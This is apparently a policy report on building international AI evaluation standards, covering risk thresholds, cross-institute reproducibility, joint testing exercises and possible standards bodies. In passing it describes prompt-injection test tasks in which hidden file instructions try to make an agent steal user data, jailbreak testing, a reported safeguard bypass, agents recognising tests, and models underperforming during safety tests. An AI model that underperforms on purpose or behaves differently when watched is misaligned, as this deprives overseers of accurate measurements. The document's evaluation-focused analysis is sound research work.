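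A large rise in a score doesn't automatically change a model's rating. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

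Expert judgement also mattered in rating Astra. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination and built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. One version of that threshold requires success against "many" well-protected critical systems, so someone has to judge how many are enough.

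OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company later released a specialised hacking model, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers.

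A limit also has to apply to a specified version of a model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in which Anthropic ran ten multistage cyber challenges five times each under each set of safeguards. With the safeguards that ordinary customers face, the model was unable to start any of the 50 attempts. It succeeded in 4 with the safeguards for approved defenders, and in 34, or 68%, with those for approved attack testers. Under a 35% limit, the public version would pass and the attack testers' version would fail. The public result is more relevant to misuse by ordinary customers, provided they can't get round the safeguards. The 68% result is more relevant for a government worried that someone might steal the model and remove its safeguards.

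It also matters when a limit applies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before outside release. A limit that applied only to sales would not cover a dangerous model that the developer used internally.

### Acceptable risk in the EU Code and ISO standards

The EU Code requires developers to set limits but lets them choose where. For each systemic risk it covers, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI uses three tiers for cyberattacks, and the top two closely follow its High and Critical thresholds. How measurable these tiers are is debatable, since it is much harder to test for "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" than for a residue in meat.

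Even a single company can use different definitions of severe harm, and testing a model cannot show which one is right. OpenAI's framework for European and Californian law includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international standards, including ISO 31000 on risk management and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. Under the ISO standards, an organisation should define how it will measure the likelihood and consequences of a harm and determine the level of risk. The paper found that developers rarely justified their thresholds or explained how a test result translated into likelihood and severity. It was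 also unclear whether the same tier meant the same level of risk in different areas. Developers had some useful practices that the general standards lacked, such as simple early tests that trigger deeper ones.

Adopting the ISO standards would therefore improve developers' reasoning, but it would not set a common limit on risk. Aviation has a numerical limit, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Aviation engineers can draw on long records of flights and component failures. Nobody has comparable records of attacks with AI-designed weapons, so a precise limit on their probability would be difficult to check.

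### The case for agreeing on methods first

Four premises support the argument that an AI body should start with test methods and leave limits on risk to states, much as the IPPC does with its diagnostic protocols.

1. Governments can use the same measurement while disagreeing about how much risk to accept.
2. They will find it easier to agree on a method than on a limit.
3. A shared method is useful before anyone agrees on a limit.
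4. States will set suitable limits themselves.

The 35% example suggests that governments can share a measurement, since the three regulators disagreed only about how to use it. Governments will probably disagree more about limits. They had an expert assessment of ractopamine and still split 69 to 67 over the limit. But measurement can also be controversial, as the EU's opposition to assessing zilpaterol showed.

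A shared test method would be useful early on because it would reduce duplicate testing and make it easier to tell whether two governments disagreed about a model's abilities or about how much risk to accept. Anthropic worries that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. It also wants third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, which goes beyond a common test.

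The weakest premise is that states will set suitable limits. Trade law lets each state choose its level of protection, but a state may choose to have no limit. Even the EU, which has a binding AI law, leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. Governments could also compete to attract developers by offering lenient limits, just as companies feel pressure to relax safeguards when their rivals do.

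OpenAI has instead proposed that leading developers adopt common capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна). Common rules would keep cautious companies from losing business to careless ones. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Common thresholds need a common measure, so agreeing on test methods first would be compatible with the proposal. But permanently leaving limits to individual states would not solve the competition problem.

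### Judgements inside a method

The test method can affect how strict a limit is. A model will probably score higher in a simulated network with no defenders than in a well-defended one, so a 35% limit would block more models if the test used the undefended network. A larger token budget can have the same effect. The scoring rule alone can reverse a decision, since a model that passes a 35% limit with 30% on single attempts would fail it with its pass@5 score of about 83%. A state that wanted lenient regulation could accept a strict-looking limit and argue for a weaker test.

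Food regulators also have to choose which tissues to test, including whether to test lung. Even a ban on all residues depends on the test method, because an inspector can act only on what an instrument detects. If laboratories buy more sensitive instruments, the ban becomes stricter without any change in the law.

Testing an AI model is only partly comparable to testing food. A piece of meat contains a definite amount of ractopamine, so two good laboratories with different instruments should get similar results. A model has no single success rate at cyberattacks, because the rate depends on the tasks, harness, budget and number of attempts.

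Codex's "defining methods" are a closer parallel. Some properties of food, such as the weight lost on drying, depend on the procedure used to measure them. For each of these, Codex recognises one method as the only way to establish the accepted value. An AI limit would likewise need to be tied to a particular test and specify the test's version, harness, budget and scoring rule. If the body changed any of these, each state would have to check whether its old limit still made sense.

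The body could leave more of the judgement to states by reporting several results for each model, such as scores with one attempt and with five, and with and without safeguards. A hospital regulator and a defence ministry could then use different figures from the same report. Members would still have to agree on the tasks, and a state that wanted a lenient result could argue for harder ones.

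## Whether institutes get the same result and how long a test stays useful

A limit tied to a particular test can work only if the score doesn't depend on who runs the test. Laboratory scientists call a test repeatable if one laboratory gets similar results when it tests the same thing again under the same conditions, and reproducible if different laboratories get similar results from the same thing. An AI test must also stay valid, so that a given score still shows the same thing about a model a year or two after experts wrote the test.

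If several institutes each test the same model many times, r is the standard deviation of one institute's repeated scores, and L is the standard deviation of the institutes' averages. A single score from any institute then has a standard deviation of √(r² + L²). If r is 2 percentage points and L is 4, this is about 4.5 points. Two runs at the same institute would differ by less than about 5.5 points 95% of the time, while runs at two different institutes could differ by 12. Averaging repeated runs reduces the variation within an institute but not the differences between institutes, so an institute whose harness makes every score too low will still get a low average.

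Food chemists estimate these quantities by sending portions of one sample to several laboratories. For AI, the Network's members agree that evaluators should report enough detail for others to replicate a result, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Network has also run three joint testing exercises, designed mainly to improve methods, so they provide more evidence about what makes results vary than about how far two institutes' scores differ.

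### The pilot and the multilingual exercise

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of one open model from Meta's Llama family in November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, which the Network published under its former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, calls it a proof of concept. The pilot let members compare their approaches to testing and start work on common practices.

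The second exercise, in February 2025, was larger. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. A response was acceptable if it did not enable or encourage harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in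 English.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. To check repeatability, the testers compared three runs in English and two in Japanese, judged them "sufficiently consistent", and used a single run for the analysis. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, in slightly different computing environments, which was the closest this exercise came to checking reproducibility. A standard would have to replace "sufficiently consistent" with a permitted difference in percentage points, so that another institute could tell whether its result was close enough.

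Grading was a larger source of variation. A language model graded the responses, and human annotators then checked them. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the response began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the automatic grader accepted it because of the warning.

Japan's institute examined 400 of one model's Japanese responses in more detail. Human annotators found 81 of them unacceptable, but the automatic grader flagged only 41 of those. An institute that relied on the grader would report about 10% of the responses as unacceptable, while one that relied on people would report about 20%. If the law set a limit of 15%, the model would pass at the first institute and fail at the second.

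Human graders were also inconsistent. Some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they looked at a response again. French and English annotators disagreed about two similar answers on disabling copyright protection because they had different views on how much detail made an answer usable. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but Canadian annotators pointed out that it had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for a violation there. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

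### Agents, tools and translation

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Nine of the Network's ten members took part, all but the United States. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

In the first strand, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary errands in which a file contained hidden instructions to steal the user's data. The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. Each figure came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks. The French and Canadian appendices give different English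 pass rates for the larger model, 60% and 57.1%, perhaps because the two institutes treated tasks that nobody could score differently.

The testers used two language models as graders this time. One disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Singapore had kept the automatic grades off the main annotation sheet, but annotators in the second exercise could see them, which may explain part of the increase. The graders were usually more lenient than people but were stricter in Mandarin, so a standard could not apply the same correction to every language.

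Translation caused problems that a test of conversation would not have had, because the institutes had to decide which parts of the agents' tool code to translate. If they translated a customer's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail regardless of what the model did.

Canada's institute found that such failures could make a model look safe. Both models failed to run tools more often in Farsi than in English. The smaller model also scored about 8 points higher in Farsi on the tests for information leaks. The testers suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in the language as they become more capable. The same score could therefore reflect caution in one language and incompetence in another. France's institute tried a grading prompt that also checked whether the tools had failed, which would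 help to distinguish caution from incompetence.

### The same hacking tests at three institutes

The cybersecurity strand was better suited to comparing results between institutes. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, labelled E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. In each puzzle the model must find a hidden string of text, so scoring takes little judgement. The institutes agreed a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They also shared software, including a version of Cybench from the American institute, although the United States did not take part.

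Results often varied between attempts at the same task. In ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode tasks, Model F had both successes and failures on 45 tasks, and Model E did on 39. The overall score was steadier, and running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce its uncertainty. For tests like these, a standard could deal with the randomness by requiring only about five attempts per task.

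Most settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra solutions. The exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average InterCode score by about 39%. The report's results section attributes this sensitivity to Model E, but its closing summary attributes it to Model F. Readers can catch such an error only if testers publish the detailed results along with the summary.

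Faults in the tests themselves were harder to dismiss. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. If every institute copied a faulty task, they would all reproduce the same wrong result.

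The exercise did not settle how closely the three institutes agree. After the baseline, each varied different settings, and the final statistical model had terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature but none for the institute that ran the test. A future exercise could measure agreement by having each institute run the same baseline separately and publish its own score. The choice of participants would also matter, because an institute that only translates and annotates cannot check whether a result is reproducible. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that across all three exercises the leaders ran the models and built the analysis tools, while Kenya and Canada had no documented runs.

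The first premise is that experts can write down a test precisely enough to share. This looks plausible for puzzles with fixed tasks, shared software and answers that a program can check, though nobody has yet published the measurement that would confirm it. The premise has much less support for tests in which someone must decide whether a response is harmful. The institutes had written criteria and annotation guides for these tests, but graders still disagreed often enough to change a regulator's decision.

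### Dangerous knowledge in many languages

The joint exercises mostly covered everyday harms. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, addresses cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tests for these risks are overwhelmingly in English, but attackers can use any language, mix several in one request, or write one language in the script of another.

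Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages. The Forum suggests testing a few priority languages fully, more languages at a basic level, and the rest against a minimum standard of safety. Testers' attempts to get round a model's safeguards should cover more languages, because an attacker can choose whichever one works. The Forum also wants testers to validate automatic graders separately in each language and to report results by language. The Japanese figures support separate validation, since a grader checked only in English would have missed half of the unacceptable responses.

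The Forum believes that translating an English test is not enough. The baseline for a human uplift study, such as what participants can find with a web search, has to be in the participants' own language. The same answer could help a Telugu speaker more than an English speaker if less of the information is online in Telugu. It could also be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials. An international body could agree on a common procedure, but it would still need separate baselines for different languages and countries.

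Testing in each language requires native speakers who also understand weapons or hacking, and such people are scarce. In the third exercise the institutes tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member, and these were among the languages in which automatic grading was least reliable. The shortage is a technical argument for wide membership, because a body that included nearly every country would recruit suitable graders more easily, though it might have more trouble keeping dangerous tasks secret.

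### How long a test can tell models apart

Even a reproducible test can stop being useful. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, stayed useful for about 14 months. In July 2025, when the test was new, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch had declared the test saturated.

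A Codex committee that began five years of work on the day FrontierMath Tier 4 launched would finish in July 2030, nearly four years after the problems stopped distinguishing the best models. Even the accelerated procedure usually takes a year or more, which would have left the test useful for about two months at most.

Tests outside mathematics age too, though mathematics may not be typical. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises an analysis of 60 language-model benchmarks, half of which were saturated. The main factors in saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of tasks. Keeping the tasks private gave no robust protection, which is not surprising, because developers can still build better models even if secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers.

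A test can also be too hard to be informative. In one set of runs in the third exercise, Models E and F solved 10.5% and 8.2% of Cybench tasks, which barely separated them. The gap was wider on InterCode, where they solved 67.5% and 56.5%. A body that wanted its test to last could include tasks well beyond current models, but many of those tasks would reveal little at first.

A saturated test can sometimes still be used to set a legal limit. If a score of 35% really marks the point of danger, a model that scores 100% is clearly beyond it, and regulators don't need to know by how much. But if the test is an easier substitute for the dangerous task, as a virology quiz is for laboratory work, harmless models will eventually score 100% too.

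### Models that notice they are being tested

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In the English tasks of the third exercise, the larger model appeared to realise it was in a simulation at least twice (about 1% of 156 tasks), and the smaller one at least five times (about 3%). Seah and colleagues noticed these cases incidentally and did not count them across languages. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, so the true rate could be much higher.

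In one case the model had to invent a false identity and apply for an American social security number. It complied, but described the exercise as a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. A model that complies because it thinks nothing is real may look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. The error can also go the other way. According to AI Evaluation Digest, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 cited evidence that some models were beginning to underperform during safety tests. Regulators therefore can't correct for models recognizing tests by adjusting every score by the same amount.

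Publishing a detailed protocol could make the problem worse. If it specified the exact wording of every instruction and the name of every simulated company, later models could learn what the test looked like from the published text. A looser protocol would make the test harder to recognise but also harder to reproduce.

Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools. In their exercise, some agents used the normal search commands of GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the simulated version could not process them. A standard could fix the structure and difficulty of a task while letting each institute change names, files and other surface details. It could also require testers to search transcripts for signs that the agent recognised the test, and to run some tasks in both an obvious simulation and a realistic setting. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to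 distrust the ordinary result.

### Tasks that testers cannot publish

The questions and model answers in a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may themselves contain instructions useful to an attacker. The Network's members have not yet agreed on what evaluators should share and withhold, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The Frontier Model Forum favours publishing the methods and overall results while keeping sensitive tasks private.

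Secrecy makes it harder for institutes to check each other's work. The Forum warns that export controls, such as the American rules on military technology, may restrict who can see a task in another country. Even allied institutes that want to run the same test could be legally unable to share it. Translation adds more people and software that could leak the test. Canada's institute used Microsoft's online translator in the joint exercises. That was reasonable for prompts on copyright and fraud, but the Forum would not want testers to put weapons questions through a service that nobody had vetted for that purpose.

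### Replacing the tasks and keeping the procedure

The obvious response to these problems is to standardise the procedure and keep changing the tasks. The Forum recommends regular refresh cycles for this reason. Technical experts could replace the tasks between meetings of governments, much as an IPPC committee approves diagnostic protocols.

New tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. If the tasks become harder and a legal limit stays at 35%, more capable models will score below it. Testers could compare the difficulty by running several older models on both sets. If those models averaged 40% on the old tasks and 32% on the new ones, the new set would be harder and the limit would need to come down. Open-weight models suit this comparison because institutes can keep copies, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. As the tasks get harder, the body would also need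 to add newer models, since the old ones would eventually solve almost nothing.

If export controls prevented trusted laboratories from sharing secret tasks, each laboratory could write its own to a common specification. The laboratories could first test the same open model on harmless public tasks and compare their results, then run their secret tasks separately. Similar results on the public tasks would show that the laboratories were competent, but not that their secret tasks were equally difficult.

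Review dates would help identify tests that have gone out of date without anyone noticing. OpenAI has said that SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, is no longer reliable because many tasks have flaws and contamination is increasingly likely, and it recommends another benchmark. Developers can switch quickly, but a standards body is slower, so it could require a review every six months, or sooner if a leading model scored above, say, 80%. Letting the old test expire automatically would be riskier, because a delay in agreeing on its replacement would leave no test at all.

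The timing part of the second premise therefore fails if an AI body applies the full Codex procedure to every set of tasks. It could hold if governments adopt only the general procedure and delegate the rest, but the experts would still have to write new tasks quickly, year after year. The Network ran three joint exercises in about eight months, from November 2024 to July 2025, far faster than Codex or the IPPC. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise, so the Network has not yet shown that it can keep up that pace.

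## The bodies that write or could write AI evaluation standards

A standards body would need experts to write new test tasks every few months, access to new models and a way to approve changes between meetings of governments. The candidates for this work are the formal standards committees, the government testing institutes, the United Nations and the AI companies, and each meets some of these requirements.

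### SC 42 and its draft on generative AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through SC 42, a joint subcommittee created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and government. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, runs the secretariat. ISO's list of organisations in liaison with SC 42 includes the WTO, the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks.

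Countries therefore vote in SC 42, but governments don't necessarily decide how their countries vote. Its parent committee, JTC 1, met in May 2026, and JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating members, including China, Russia, the United States, India and Nigeria. AI companies can also help draft standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 among nearly a dozen standards groups and similar projects the company takes part in.

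A draft of a full international standard goes to all ISO member bodies for a three-month ballot. According to ISO, it passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The ractopamine limits would have failed under this rule and under the IPPC's.

The process takes up to 36 months by default and about nine on the shortest path, according to Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Norwegian training course for people who work on standards. On the shortest path, a proposal goes straight to the main ballot, but the default periods for voting and translation still add up to 32 weeks, so most of the nine months is waiting time that faster drafting could not remove.

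SC 42's most relevant project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. It is planned as a Technical Specification, which needs approval from the committee but not from ISO's whole membership. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* shows that the ballot on starting the project closed on 10 June 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* lists 12 September as the day work began. In June 2026 ISO still had the project at stage 20.00, for newly registered projects, although a working group had prepared a draft.

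Publicity for the project has overstated its progress. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), issued for an SC 42 meeting of more than 250 experts in Singapore, called it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) more cautiously called it a proposed standard and noted that ISO texts typically go through several years of review and voting.

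The draft covers benchmarking and red teaming of systems that take text and produce text, such as chatbots and code generators. In red teaming, people or models improvise prompts to find a system's weaknesses. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a summary of the proposal by the British standards body BSI, cites the Network's first two joint exercises as examples of institutes combining such methods, so SC 42 is already drawing on the institutes' work.

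The proposal deliberately leaves out quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts, so one laboratory could use 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both could comply. If a model gave unacceptable answers to 30% of the prompts, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points for the first laboratory and 0.65 for the second. Leaving out numbers makes the text easier to agree on and slower to go out of date, but two institutes that wanted comparable scores would need another document to specify those numbers.

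A related text, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, probably took almost four years to develop. It explains how to apply an existing series of software testing standards to AI. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* records a proposal from January 2022 with a very similar scope, which seems likely to be the same project, and ISO (2025) published the finished text in November 2025.

ISO standards are voluntary, though a law or contract can refer to them. The EU's standards organisations have only begun to supply harmonised standards for the AI Act. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the European Commission published the reference to the first one in October 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. That standard covers quality management by companies that provide high-risk AI systems. A harmonised standard for evaluating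 frontier models would be a separate and probably harder project.

Countries that supply drafters gain influence over what the committees write. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) reports a Chinese official as saying that China leads 29 basic AI projects in ISO and IEC and coordinates 49 more on uses in particular industries. A second official said that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led data quality standard as an important reference for checking compliance. The second official's institute works on such standards, so it has an interest in presenting them as influential. Even so, the figures are strong evidence that formal standards bodies are not closed to China.

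### The Network of government institutes

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 they renamed it, dropping "safety" in favour of "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), a British government press release, says the new name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

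The members work by discussion and publish what they can agree on. The San Diego meeting led to a list of eight areas of consensus in February 2026, and the guide to automated evaluation followed in July. The process took about seven months from meeting to guide, slightly less than ISO's shortest path. The Network had an easier task, though, because ten institutes were writing non-binding advice and had an American draft to build on.

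The February list was quite general. It included having a clear objective for an evaluation and making the main findings understandable to non-specialists. According to the UK AI Security Institute, participants could not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. They also left open whether evaluators should start from a risk model, a theory of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. An international standard for dangerous capabilities would have to settle both points.

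By July three institutes had published answers to other questions from the list. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system instead of the model alone, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritize when time and money are short. AISI presents these as the work of individual institutes, so they don't show that all ten members agree.

The guide has no legal force, and each member decides how to promote it. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) offers the guide to independent evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

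The Network's greatest advantage is that its members include institutes that test frontier models themselves. OpenAI says its testing partnerships with the American and British institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. But a new member of the Network would not necessarily get the same access as those two institutes.

Opening the Network to every country would also change its character. NIST, which houses the American institute, says the institute takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Governments pursue national interests in Codex too, and can raise trade concerns at several steps of its procedure. But a member that sees the Network partly as a way to oppose certain governments would probably not want them to help write its tests.

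### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise existing research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation. The Assembly planned the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither has a mandate to adopt technical standards.

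The panel's members, like those of the expert committees that advise Codex, serve as individuals rather than as delegates. But those committees examine a particular drug or pesticide and recommend a limit. To do the same for AI, the panel would have to examine particular models, which would require access to them, more staff and a new mandate.

In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited it in October as an example of an international mechanism for sharing information about incidents. Gill also called for certified independent auditors and for minimum standards for AI testing, similar to those in accounting and finance, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. A private board writes the most widely used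 international accounting standards, and governments decide whether companies must follow them, so Gill's aims might not require a new intergovernmental body.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety at the General Assembly the same month. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and a way of making decisions but leaves the details to later agreements. Such a treaty could name a standards body, as the SPS Agreement names Codex, and require governments to use that body's tests.

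A convention would take a long time. Governments opened the UN climate convention for signature in 1992, and its first protocol with binding emissions targets took effect in 2005. Governments might move faster on AI if a serious accident frightened enough of them, but ratification alone often takes years. A convention also needs states that want it. In September Singapore joined more than 20 other countries and the EU in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models. The following month the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, rejected leaving cybersecurity to slow, bureaucratic international institutions and favored cooperation among willing partners.

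### The companies' plan for a self-regulator

In June 2026 the US government placed two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls within days of their release. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but it had to disable both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later. It complained that the negotiations had followed no rules or protocol.

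Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his proposal for a standards body the following month. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

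The body would test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and deception. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, wherever the developer was based. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably, and that Hassabis wanted the body to be running before the end of the year.

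The longest review, at thirty days, would include about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that the EU Code treats as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. A company that submitted its model ten days before release would give the testers much less time. Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The proposed ban could keep a company from selling its model in the United States, but it could not stop anyone from downloading a model whose parameters were already public.

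OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

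Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The lack of oversight matters because the real FINRA depends on the government for much of its power. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency approves its rules. Without those features, the AI version would be closer to an ordinary trade association with a testing programme.

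李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the planned authority would support independent testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The American government institute already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that the institute had enough resources.

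The authority would also decide which models needed testing. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, though they might face later ones if they built more capable models. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would create a barrier for competitors, particularly open-source developers. Exempting less capable models would reduce that risk, but the largest companies would still set the rules for when their rivals lost the exemption.

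By late September the authority still had no confirmed leader, membership rules or enforcement powers. On 29 September six companies, including the three behind the plan, signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, make an internal team responsible for verification, use an independent external auditor and assign oversight to a board committee. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter, points out that the 308-word text contains no deadlines, penalties or named auditors. The accord doesn't specify a test either, so two companies' auditors could use quite different ones.

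In October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, including how to report them. The companies' planned authority would cover some of the same subjects. It could adopt these practices instead of writing its own, which would save time and make it easier for the government to accept the result.

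OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which is to turn international standards into detailed criteria that assessors can check. Appia would need an existing standard to work from, but it could be useful whichever body wrote the standard, particularly if the text was as general as 42119-8.

### Aviation, nuclear inspection and finance as models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with Hassabis that someone should test models before release, but wants a public agency to do it. The agency would be based on the US Federal Aviation Administration and have legal power to block unsafe models. This would solve enforcement within the United States, but it would produce an international standard only if other countries copied the agency's tests or agreed to accept its results.

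Civil aviation also has an international body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose 36-state Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A country that does not comply with a standard must report the difference. Countries must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum, so a country whose rules fall below that minimum risks having its aircraft turned away.

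In 2023, Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation that borrows from this system. It would certify countries, not companies, after checking that they properly oversaw their own developers. Other states could refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. This is stronger than the Codex arrangement because a country with no rules for AI would lose trade. However, governments would have to let an international body judge how well they regulate, and powerful ones might refuse.

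The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, appeals as a model to people who worry most about secret or reckless AI development. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need a similar authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Such an authority could inspect even models that a developer never sold.

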